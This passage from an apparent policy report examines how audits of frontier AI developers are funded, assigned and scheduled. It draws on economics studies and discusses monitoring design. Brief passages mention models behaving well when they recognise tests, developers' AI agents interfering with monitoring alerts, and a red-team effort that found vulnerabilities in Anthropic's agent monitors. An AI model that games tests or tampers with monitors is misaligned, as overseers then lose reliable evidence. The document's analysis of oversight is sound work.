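AI audits rely more on judgment than these do, which matters most for the accuracy bonus. Two competent people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, so a large difference is evidence of cheating or carelessness. But competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have a reason to guess what the other would say, and the safest guess would often be the conventional view. A bonus would suit the parts of an AI audit that have a checkable answer, such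 as whether staff ran a test on the version that the company released.

### Bond ratings and exhaust tests

Two studies of other industries look more narrowly at payment and choice, though neither was an experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change in 1970, so its ratings of the same bonds served as a benchmark. Among bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before it switched. After the switch, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

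Standard and Poor's might have been too harsh before, so its higher ratings were not necessarily worse. But ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect a conflict of interest to show. Duflo and colleagues also mention a later comparison of two agencies by Strobl and Xia, which found that the agency paid by issuers rated companies more generously than the one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

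Charging the users of a report would not fund AI safety audits meant for the public, because people could read an audit without paying as soon as it was published. Rating agencies are often thought to have stopped charging investors partly because photocopiers created the same problem. Some customers might still pay for private advice about which AI model to buy.

The second study, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), examined 28 million of the exhaust tests that cars must pass in New York State, conducted at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state restricted what garages could charge, they could not easily compete on price, but they could compete by being lenient.

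A larger supply of AI auditors may not solve the problem of independence. It would shorten queues and make it easier for a regulator to strike off a bad auditor, but if developers choose their own auditors, it would also give them more places to go after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless government oversees them.

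### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR does not accept money from the developers, including donations that their employees make or direct. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Britain's AISI also supports it.

METR has raised substantial funds despite refusing the money. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was looking for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would support a staff of 50 for nearly three years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so finding more people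 with the right skills may now be harder than finding the money. It is still small beside Accenture and Anthropic, which together plan to invest at least $400 million a year in evaluation.

Philanthropic funding has its own conflicts of interest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. An evaluator funded by such people might fear losing its next grant if it published a reassuring report. A developer could reasonably object to this incentive, which is the opposite of the one facing an auditor paid by the developer. METR has published at least one result that is evidence against this suspicion, a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI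 tools, but one paper cannot settle the matter.

Donors may also own part of a developer. METR gets some of its money through the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so David Sacks had a point when he said that METR was connected with Anthropic's investors. This tie is much weaker than a fee, because Tallinn does not manage Anthropic and METR has many other donors. People who worried early about AI were among the first to fund both safety research and Anthropic, so an evaluator that refused money from everyone with a stake would have few large donors left.

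Commercial evaluators answer to investors as well as clients. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. In February 2025, Scale AI became the first outside evaluator that the US AI Safety Institute authorised to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale AI as primarily a supplier of AI training data, so the companies whose models it might test were also the natural customers for its main product.

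The chance of being bought by a developer can be worth more to an evaluator's owners than any audit fee. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. Even a 1% chance of such an offer is worth $50 million, over a hundred times the lower estimate for a basic audit. This gives the owners a reason not to annoy likely buyers. Paying evaluators from a public pool would not remove that incentive, so a law would have to forbid developers from buying an evaluator for some years after it assesses them.

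Free computing from developers is easier to deal with. METR says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers sell model use. Donors or a pooled fund could pay for the tokens at the ordinary price, but auditors would still need a legal right to access unreleased models.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch did not disclose until 20 December that OpenAI had paid for the work. On the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

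Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

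Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, though the model version and the set of problems differed somewhat from those behind the December score. Epoch was evidently willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. The harm came from disclosing the relationship so late. People who read about the score in December had only just had a chance to learn of it, so they could not take it into account, and contributors could not decide whether to take part on those terms.

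Epoch now publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, in October 2026. A list like this costs almost nothing to keep and lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't reduce them.

### Six ways to pay for an audit

The arrangements on offer put the power to choose and the duty to pay in different hands.

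| Design | Main advantage | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Money is available at once and grows with demand | The developer drops strict auditors |
| Developers pay a levy into a pool | No single developer can withhold a fee | Developers or politicians gain control of the pool |
| A regulator assigns auditors at random | Leniency no longer wins clients | Too few auditors are qualified, or the draw sends the wrong specialist |
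| The state gives grants | Developers have no say over the money | A government that favours its own companies cuts the grant |
| Philanthropists give grants | Evaluators can start without any new law | Donors have their own beliefs and investments, and may lose interest |
| An insurer pays | The insurer loses money if it misses a danger | Its losses stop at the policy limit, and developers shop for easy insurers |

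Most current law uses the first design, including the Illinois act. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage leads, endorsed that act when it was a bill. Brundage and his co-authors nevertheless want alternatives to payment by the client. The endorsement was defensible, because a legislature can more easily change who pays for an existing audit than create the audit and the levy together. However, Gujarat's system ran on client fees for more than a decade before anyone tested a replacement.

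A levy and random assignment address different problems and work better together. If all developers paid into a pool that funded the audits, but each still picked its own auditor, strict auditors would still lose clients to lenient ones. If a regulator assigned the auditor but the developer negotiated the fee, the developer could push the fee too low to cover a thorough audit.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a single fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion. Even the smaller sum would cover a year of the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, if their cost estimates are about right.

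An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and limit how long each one could assess the same company. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie also hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments, though they admit the potential scale of AI accidents makes this difficult.

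The fund's weak point is that contributions would be voluntary, at least at first, and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. No developer could dismiss an assessor, but any of them could leave the fund, and a few large contributors could together ask for a more lenient administrator. A statute could fix this by making contributions compulsory. Rotation would also be of limited help, since Gujarat already capped each audit firm's time with a plant at three years and its auditors still invented readings.

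Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began when more than 20 businessmen formed an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The example supports them only in part. Boiler owners had good reason to want honest inspections because the next explosion might destroy their own property, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on strangers.

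The same question of control arises over the industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that the body would test advanced models before release and that the discussions grew out of Demis Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator. Hassabis modelled his proposal on a stockbrokers' body funded largely by fees from the firms it regulates. An AI body funded in the same way could pool money from all the developers and still depend on them collectively.

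### Paying auditors for what they find

A government could focus on what auditors are paid for rather than who pays them, for example by offering a bounty whenever they catch a developer behaving unsafely. Bova's *Both eyes open* (2024), the published version of the model of private regulators mentioned earlier, explains why such bounties can backfire.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can spend money on good tests, which have some chance of catching unsafe work, or save the money and catch nothing. Each company sees which choice its auditor has made before deciding whether to work safely. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when their auditor runs good tests. The government cannot tell which auditors run good tests, so paying them all the same amount achieves nothing, because an auditor that skips the tests gets the same payment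 and has lower costs.

Suppose good tests cost an auditor $1 million, and the government pays a $3 million bounty for each unsafe company the auditor catches. A company of the third kind behaves safely if its auditor is good. The auditor has then done what the public wanted, but it has caught nobody and lost $1 million. It will stop buying good tests, and the company will then stop being careful.

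Bova instead recommends a default payment that the government withholds only after a proven miss. Under this scheme, the good auditor in the example keeps $2 million after costs, while a bad one keeps the full $3 million if nobody discovers its failure. If the government has a 20% chance of discovering it, the bad auditor can expect $2.4 million, which is still more than the good auditor keeps. Good work becomes more profitable only if that chance exceeds one third.

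This fits the experience in Gujarat, where the bonus rewarded accuracy rather than the discovery of pollution. Auditors of clean plants could earn it too, and no auditor had anything to gain by exaggerating. The bonus needed backchecks to work.

The simplified model assumes that companies and auditors gradually copy whatever has paid well for others, which describes a crowded market better than it describes half a dozen developers with their own lawyers and economists. Paying auditors has weaker benefits when the model includes only about ten AI companies, and there are probably fewer frontier developers than that. Reducing the number of auditors to about ten doesn't change the results. Bova also warns that effective auditors will sometimes slow down companies whose work was never dangerous, though in the model private auditors strike a better balance than direct regulation by a government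 that is unsure of the risks.

### Random assignment with few auditors

The researchers in Gujarat could choose from 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and firms offered to do more of the work than was available. By contrast, few of the several dozen organisations that evaluate AI could audit a whole developer, and conflicts of interest would disqualify some of those. If ten could do it, but four had other business with the developer and two more were fully booked, the regulator would have four to choose from.

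Choosing auditors at random can be useful even when there are only four to choose from. Its main purpose is to make leniency unprofitable, and the number of auditors matters little for this. If a developer cannot influence which auditor it gets next year, an auditor gains no future audits by pleasing it. Four auditors could also handle the workload, since there are few developers. Six developers that each needed one four-month audit a year would keep two teams busy full-time.

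A developer that knew it would be assigned one of only four audit firms could also court all of them, at little expense, with consulting contracts, jobs for their staff or hints about a takeover. A plant in Gujarat would have had to court several dozen. Assignment therefore requires a ban on other business between developers and everyone in the pool, and that ban would shrink the pool.

AI auditors are also not interchangeable. Any certified team in Gujarat could take a water sample, but a group that studies how models deceive people may know little about pathogens. Each new auditor would also have to spend weeks learning how the developer's systems work, whereas a Gujarat auditor visited a plant for three days a year. Drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort, so a term of two or three years makes more sense, provided the developer can't end it early because it dislikes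 a report.

Developers could fairly object that an assigned auditor might be careless with their secrets. A textile plant had few to lose, whereas a frontier developer could lose a model worth billions of dollars. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer should be able to object to an assigned auditor on security grounds, but the regulator would have to decide whether the objection was sound, because a developer that could refuse auditors freely would be choosing its own again. The regulator would also have to publish how often each developer objected.

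A regulator could also begin by assigning only the people who backcheck audits. Backchecks take less time than full audits and can cover a single subject, so many more organisations are qualified to do them, including university groups and accounting firms. The developer would keep its usual auditor for the main work, but that auditor would know that someone else might repeat any part of it, and that neither the auditor nor the developer would have any say in who did so.

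## Periodic, random and continuous checks compared in theory

A regulator has to decide when to check a developer, as well as who does the checking and who pays. Checks are meant to find unintended failures, such as a filter that an engineer switched off by mistake, and to deter a firm that would cut corners if it expected to get away with it. The best schedule for finding mistakes is often a poor one for deterring firms. A mistake is as likely to happen the day after an inspection as the day before, but a firm that knows the date can behave well just in time.

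### How long a mistake stays hidden

Suppose that checks come every *T* months and that a failure can begin at any moment between two of them. The next check is then *T*/2 months away on average. Let *d* be the chance that a check finds the failure. (In earlier sections, *d* was the chance that a developer dismisses its auditor.) If each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, it takes 1/*d* checks on average to find the failure. The inspector therefore misses it 1/*d* − 1 times on average, and each miss adds a full gap. The average delay is

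*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

If the inspector instead comes at random, with the same average gap but an equal chance of a visit every day, the average wait for the next visit is *T* rather than *T*/2. This is because a failure is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. For example, gaps of 2 and 22 months average 12 months, but a failure has an 11 in 12 chance of beginning in the longer one. The average delay with random checks is *T*/*d*, which is always *T*/2 longer than with fixed checks.

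| Average delay in months | Fixed dates | Random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly check that finds 90% of failures | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Quarterly check that finds 30% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Quarterly check that finds 50% | 4.5 | 6 |

When checks happen on fixed dates, four shallow checks a year are slightly worse than one thorough check, but they become better once each shallow check finds more than about 34% of failures. A regulator that wants frequent checks therefore has to consider how much depth it would lose by making them short.

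The formulas overstate how much repeated shallow checks find, because they assume that a check in June has a fresh chance of finding a failure missed in March. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a failure, four independent checks would find 76% of failures within a year. But suppose the checks test only the public version of a model, and 70% of failures are in the version that staff use. The checks would then find only 30% of failures, however often they were repeated. More frequent checks help only if some of them cover a different part of the system or use a different method. Similarly, if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating tests it recognises won't reveal its failures.

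### Deterring a firm that knows the date

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice that people make when they expect to gain from it. Let *G* be what a firm gains from a breach, *p* the chance that an inspector detects it and *F* the penalty, including any business the firm loses. The firm complies if

*pF* > *G*.

If a developer could save $10 million by skipping a set of safety tests and had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. At the same chance of detection, Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would by itself deter only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the developer.

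A firm cannot pay more than it owns, and a court may refuse to ruin a company over one lapse. These limits undermine a strategy that would save the regulator money in principle, which is to inspect very rarely and impose enormous penalties. The regulator then has to raise *p* at every moment when the firm could misbehave.

Suppose a developer saves $1 million for each week it runs without a safeguard, which it can restore overnight without leaving a trace. If an inspector finds the safeguard missing, the developer loses $60 million. With one check a year, in a week the developer knows in advance, it can drop the safeguard for the other 51 weeks and save $51 million without risking the penalty. If every week instead has a 1 in 52 chance of a check, the expected penalty for running without the safeguard is about $1.15 million a week. That is more than the developer saves, so it keeps the safeguard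 on all year.

The inspector visits once a year on average under both the periodic and the random schedule. Random checks improve deterrence, but they leave an accidental failure hidden for an average of 52 weeks instead of 26, even if every check would find it.

A regulator could compromise by making one surprise visit in each calendar year. A mistake would then go unchecked for seven months on average, compared with six for a fixed yearly date and twelve for fully random visits. However, a developer visited in February would know that no other visit could come before January, so the regulator would have to keep some chance of a second visit.

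Surprise checks also depend on secrecy, which leaks from the American accounting board to KPMG undermined. An evaluator that needs a developer to arrange passes, computers and interviews can hardly arrive unannounced unless the developer has agreed in advance to provide them.

### When to announce the check

Random checks deterred the developer in the example because the penalty was large enough. If the penalty were $40 million, the expected penalty for dropping the safeguard would be only $0.77 million a week, and the developer would drop it all year. An announced check would at least make the developer comply for one week.

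Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, models when police should announce where their patrols are and when they should hide them. The police have a limited budget, and a patrol catches only drivers who are speeding at that moment. Suppose there are 10 patrols for 100 miles of road, drivers gain $25 from speeding over any one mile, and the fine is $200. If the police hide the patrols at random, drivers have a 10% chance of a fine on each mile. The expected fine is $20, less than the gain from speeding, so everybody speeds everywhere. If the police announce where the patrols are, drivers slow down for those 10 miles. With 13 hidden patrols, the expected fine rises to $26, and drivers slow down on the whole road.

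Monitoring should therefore be predictable when spreading it effectively would be too expensive, and random otherwise. Lazear applies this to school tests and recommends telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will require, because the threat of being tested on anything would not make studying worthwhile for them.

The police with 10 patrols could also do better than announcing every position by naming 75 miles that they will patrol and hiding the cars within them. The chance of a fine on each of those miles is then 13.3%, which is enough to slow drivers on all 75. Similarly, an auditor with a small budget could announce that it will examine the security of model weights and the monitoring of AI agents, but not which systems or weeks it will look at. But the developer may then neglect everything the auditor has left out, just as drivers may speed on the other 25 miles.

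### Fixed, random and mixed schedules

A developer cannot build a competent security team in the week before an inspection. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models firms whose quality lasts for some time. Quality is either high or low and changes by chance, but effort makes high quality more likely. The public sees quality only when a regulator inspects the firm and publishes the result. The firm earns more when its reputation is better, and the regulator imposes no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

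Effort today benefits the firm only if quality is still high at the next inspection, so the firm has little reason to try when that inspection is far off. Let *k* be the cost of effort as a fraction of the income from a perfect reputation, *r* the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *λ* the rate at which quality changes, and *t* the number of years until the next inspection. The firm makes full effort as long as the expected value of e<sup>−(*r*+*λ*)*t*</sup> never falls below *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

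With *k* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1, this threshold is 0.22. Fixed inspections have to come at least every 16.5 months, while random ones can be 39 months apart on average. Under a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to inspect often enough to make the incentive sufficient at that moment, which makes it stronger than necessary for the rest of the period. A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive just strong enough throughout. Random inspection reduces the number of inspections much less when effort costs the firm more. If *k* is 0.8, fixed inspections have to come every six weeks, and random ones about every six and a half on average.

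The regulator may also want to know about quality for its own sake, for instance to warn customers. Its uncertainty grows with time since the last inspection, so it learns most from inspections that are spread out. Random dates sometimes fall too close together, and a second inspection the day after the first would reveal almost nothing new.

Varas and colleagues prove that the best schedule is fixed if the regulator mainly wants information and random if it mainly needs to motivate the firm. When both matter, the best schedule may be a mixture in which each firm gets a "holiday" from inspection after it is inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms and moves the others to a second group, in which every firm faces the same chance of inspection at any time.

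Fixed inspection dates work better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator will then inspect often enough for its own information that the firm always has a reason to make an effort. Random dates become more attractive when inspections are expensive, effort is costly for the firm or quality changes very quickly. Varas and colleagues expect that adding limited fines would favour fixed dates, since the fines would partly motivate the firm. They also find that bad news about a firm often justifies inspecting it more frequently, which supports reviews triggered by incidents.

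The assumption that the regulator commits to its schedule is harder to satisfy in AI than in most industries. With thousands of restaurants, a regulator can show that it inspects a random tenth of them each month. With six frontier developers, nobody could tell from the record of visits whether the regulator had drawn the dates at random, delayed a visit to a favoured company or singled out an unpopular one. The regulator could address this by having another body draw the dates and publish the draw afterwards.

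### When old misconduct can still come to light

In the example of the missing safeguard, random visits worked better because the developer could remove every trace of the lapse. If tamper-proof records had preserved the evidence, the December inspector would have discovered the January lapse, and the developer would have gained little from knowing the inspection date in advance.

In another economic model, a principal hires an agent for a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The agent can work or shirk. An inspection reveals any past shirking, and an agent who fails one loses the project. Fixed and random inspections are equally good if shirking doesn't affect how long the project lasts. The advantage of random inspections in the earlier models therefore depended on inspections revealing only the present state of affairs.

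The balance between fixed and random inspections changes if shirking affects how long the project lasts. Suppose the agent's task is innovation, such as a start-up founder's search for a discovery. A founder who shirks delays the discovery and draws the investors' money for longer, so he expects to still be there for a distant inspection and has reason to fear it. Fixed dates are then the cheapest way to keep him working. If the task is maintenance, such as guarding a nuclear plant, shirking is likely to cause a breakdown that ends the job anyway. A guard who shirks may be out of work before a distant inspection happens, so the chance of one tomorrow worries him more. Random inspections are then the cheapest.

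Many of a frontier developer's duties to the public are maintenance in this sense, such as protecting model weights and keeping monitors running. This would favour random checks even for developers with good records. But the result assumes that the regulator can end the project after one failed inspection, which no regulator is likely to do to a large AI company for a minor lapse.

Two changes to the model matter for AI. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, a second inspection soon after the first will probably find nothing new, so inspections should be further apart. If evidence disappears once the agent goes back to work, the agent can shirk until shortly before a known inspection date, so random inspections are best again. A rule that developers must keep their logs for two years therefore affects how often and how unpredictably an overseer needs to inspect.

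Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a regulator that wants a firm both to comply and to admit when it doesn't. In their model, the regulator achieves the most compliance by inspecting on a fixed cycle and suspending inspections while the firm admits to being out of compliance. The inspections exist to catch firms that falsely claim to comply, so an inspector would learn little by visiting a firm that has already admitted it doesn't. An AI regulator following this approach would inspect developers that report no incidents.

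### Checking all the time

As the gap between checks shrinks, both problems seem to disappear. A monitor that checked every hour, with only a 1% chance of noticing a failure each time, would find it in about four days on average. The firm would also have no unwatched period to exploit, so it would no longer matter whether dates were fixed or random. The main advantage for AI oversight is speed, since a quarterly inspection has only about a 3% chance of falling within an incident that lasts three days.

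The four-day figure again assumes that the checks are independent. This is least plausible when the same software reads the same records every hour, because if it cannot detect a certain kind of attack in one check, it won't detect it in the next.

Cost also limits frequency. Suppose a check costs *C*, failures begin at a rate of *f* a month, and each does *H* of harm for every month that it stays hidden. The checks cost *C*/*T* a month and the hidden failures cost *fHT*(1/*d* − 1/2), so the total is lowest when

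*T* = √(*C* / (*fH*(1/*d* − 1/2))).

If a check costs $500,000 and finds 90% of failures, and the developer has one failure a year that does $1 million of harm a month, the best gap between checks is about three months. The best gap scales with the square root of the check's cost divided by the harm, so checking ten times as often makes sense only if the harm is 100 times greater or the check costs a hundredth as much. Software can reduce the cost of reading a log that much, but not the cost of interviewing an engineer, so some parts of an audit will remain periodic however fast the models change.

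A monitor that checks every action will also raise many false alarms. Suppose a developer's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the developer needs 21 people working eight-hour days to review them all. These reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false alarms, and might well start closing alarms without reading them.

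A second monitor that examined only the flagged actions could help. If it passed on 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 18 alarms a day, eight of them real. It would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) supports using fewer, better alarms. In its model, an employer designs the monitoring, and the best design produces rare but informative signals. When the employer wants lasting effort, these signals are warnings of bad conduct that lead to immediate dismissal, and they become rarer and more precise over time. Continuous monitoring therefore doesn't require frequent reports.

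Another weakness of continuous monitoring, which an inspector's visit may not share, is that the evidence usually comes from the developer's own systems. The developer decides which actions the software records, and unrecorded actions raise no alarm. The developer's own agents may also interfere with the evidence, as OpenAI's were able to do with monitoring alerts. An overseer who receives a steady flow of reassuring data may have less reason to ask what is missing.

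Someone therefore has to check the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It argues that evaluators should examine whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they flag harm reliably, and whether anyone reviews the flags properly.

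An overseer could measure a monitor's accuracy by secretly planting harmless imitations of harmful actions and counting how many it flags. Even if the monitor flagged all of 50 planted actions, it might still miss up to about 6% of similar ones (at 95% confidence), and the overseer would learn nothing about kinds of harm that nobody had thought to imitate. The delay formula also applies to faults in the monitor. If an overseer tests the monitor once a year and always finds any fault present, a fault will last six months on average, during which the developer may miss everything the monitor was supposed to catch.

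### The conditions that favour each schedule

Continuous monitoring suits dangers that can cause serious harm within days and leave records that software can read, such as agents probing computers outside their test environment. It requires enough people to review the alarms, and the monitor must be tested in a way the developer doesn't control.

Random checks are best for duties that a developer can drop and resume quickly without leaving a trace. For example, an inspector might ask on an unannounced day to see who can copy the model weights. The penalty has to be large enough that even a small daily chance of detection deters the developer. If it isn't, the overseer should announce a narrower subject and keep only the details secret.

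Event-triggered reviews are best when failures come from identifiable changes. If every failure enters with a new release, and a check immediately follows each release, the average delay falls to *T*(1/*d* − 1), where *T* is now the time between releases. With quarterly releases and a check that finds 90% of failures, the average delay is ten days, compared with nearly two months for the same number of checks on dates unrelated to the releases. But a developer could avoid a review by describing a large change as small, so an outsider needs some way to learn of unannounced changes.

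Periodic checks on fixed dates suit things that change slowly and that a developer cannot fix just before a visit, such as the competence of its security staff or the way its board handles warnings. They also suit long, thorough audits, which take months to prepare and would be hard to do unannounced. They deter misconduct only if the evidence survives until the auditor arrives, so an overseer that relies on them should also require the developer to keep its records and test whether the developer can alter them.

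## What is known about how often to check

In theory, a firm that knows the inspection date can wait until just before it to comply. Records from air monitoring, factory inspections, bank examinations and medical device certification show how often this happens and whether more frequent checks prevent it.

### When everyone knows the date

The Clean Air Act requires American counties to keep fine particles in the air below legal limits. To save money, many monitoring sites take a reading only one day in six, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year's calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 and found that the air near 1,193 of these sites held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

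The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was much larger when a county was at risk of penalties. It exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when its air had recently been clean. A county that breaks the limits can lose federal highway money, and its factories face stricter permits. Local governments seem to have helped keep the readings down. They were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one.

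Two further results make it hard to attribute the gap to anything but the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap around more than 800 monitors of other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same schedule but had no legal limit on their readings. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days.

Zou also found no significant gap at sites that took readings one day in three, and suggested that doubling the frequency might remove most of the gaming. However, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimated that, from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher when one-day-in-three monitors were off and 4% higher when daily monitors were off, although daily monitors have no scheduled days off. The result for one-day-in-six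 monitors was inconclusive. Local agencies might be switching monitors off on days when they expect bad air, but the analysis does not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. The inspector general advised the EPA to stop publishing the calendar and to screen its monitors against other measurements, and the EPA agreed.

Announced visits failed more badly at PIP, a French breast implant maker whose quality system TÜV Rheinland certified. PIP's staff removed the evidence of cheap silicone before each annual inspection, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, and about 300,000 women received the implants.

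A French court later said that the "slightest unannounced inspection" would easily have exposed PIP, Medical Xpress (2017) reported. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* says that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. The court had the benefit of hindsight, and a surprise visitor who looked only at paperwork might still have missed the silicone. French regulators found it in March 2010, when they inspected the premises because complaints had risen and PIP's answers to them were inconsistent, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). The inspectors looked at what went into the implants.

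Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the old EU directive already allowed the certifier to visit unannounced, but that the EU's highest court found no general duty to do so. It also reports that France's supreme court held that a certifier with evidence of a faulty device must inspect the devices and purchasing records and visit without warning. A certifier has little reason to make optional surprise visits to a client that pays it.

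The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires surprise audits at least once every five years, in addition to yearly announced ones. It also requires certifiers to test samples of the product. One surprise audit in five years may be enough to deter a company that expects a single discovery to end its business. It does much less to limit the harm from a company that isn't deterred. If the dates were fully random, the average wait between the start of a fraud and the next surprise audit would also be five years.

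### Whether more checks help

Extra inspections may achieve little if they go to the wrong places. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a group of industrial plants. They assigned the extra inspections at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When it chose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using simulations from a model of these choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. The estimate therefore depends on the model as well as the experiment. The regulator also had poor information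 about pollution, so better information would have made its chosen visits even more useful.

The result is compatible with the theory that random checks deter firms best, because the experiment randomised which plants received the extra visits, whereas the theory is about when a visit comes. A regulator can choose the plant it suspects most and still arrive unannounced. There are about six frontier developers, so an overseer of AI could visit all of them and would mainly have to choose what to examine at each. The Indian evidence suggests that it should spend most of its time where it has a reason to worry, for example on a group of agents whose monitors have raised unusual alarms. It should still choose a small share of its checks at random, because otherwise it would miss problems in places it doesn't suspect.

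American banks provide evidence on the effect of frequency. Examiners must visit larger banks at least once a year, but may leave small, healthy ones for 18 months. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks just above and below the size threshold, which should differ little except in how often examiners visit. Congress has moved the threshold several times, so they could also separate the effect of examinations from other effects of a bank's size. According to Sun's (2014) discussion of the paper, they found that more frequent examination raised banks' return on equity by reducing their losses on loans.

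The extra examinations surprisingly made banks more profitable, apparently because examiners caught mistakes that the banks themselves would have wanted to avoid. If bankers had knowingly been taking risks that paid off, closer supervision should have reduced their profits. Fixed examination dates work well for catching unnoticed mistakes, since a bank that is unaware of a mistake won't try to hide it before the examiners arrive.

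The study has limits that matter for AI. Emmons (2012), discussing an earlier draft, objected that it covers only small American banks and cannot be generalised to large ones. Rezende and Wu both worked at the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises banks. The study also compares intervals of roughly 12 and 18 months, so it is little help in judging the benefit of weekly checks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* adds some evidence on bigger banks. The largest banks in each supervisory district get more attention from examiners than similar banks elsewhere. Their loans were less risky and their results steadier, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, more attention here means more work by supervisors, not necessarily more frequent visits.

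### How quickly findings about AI go out of date

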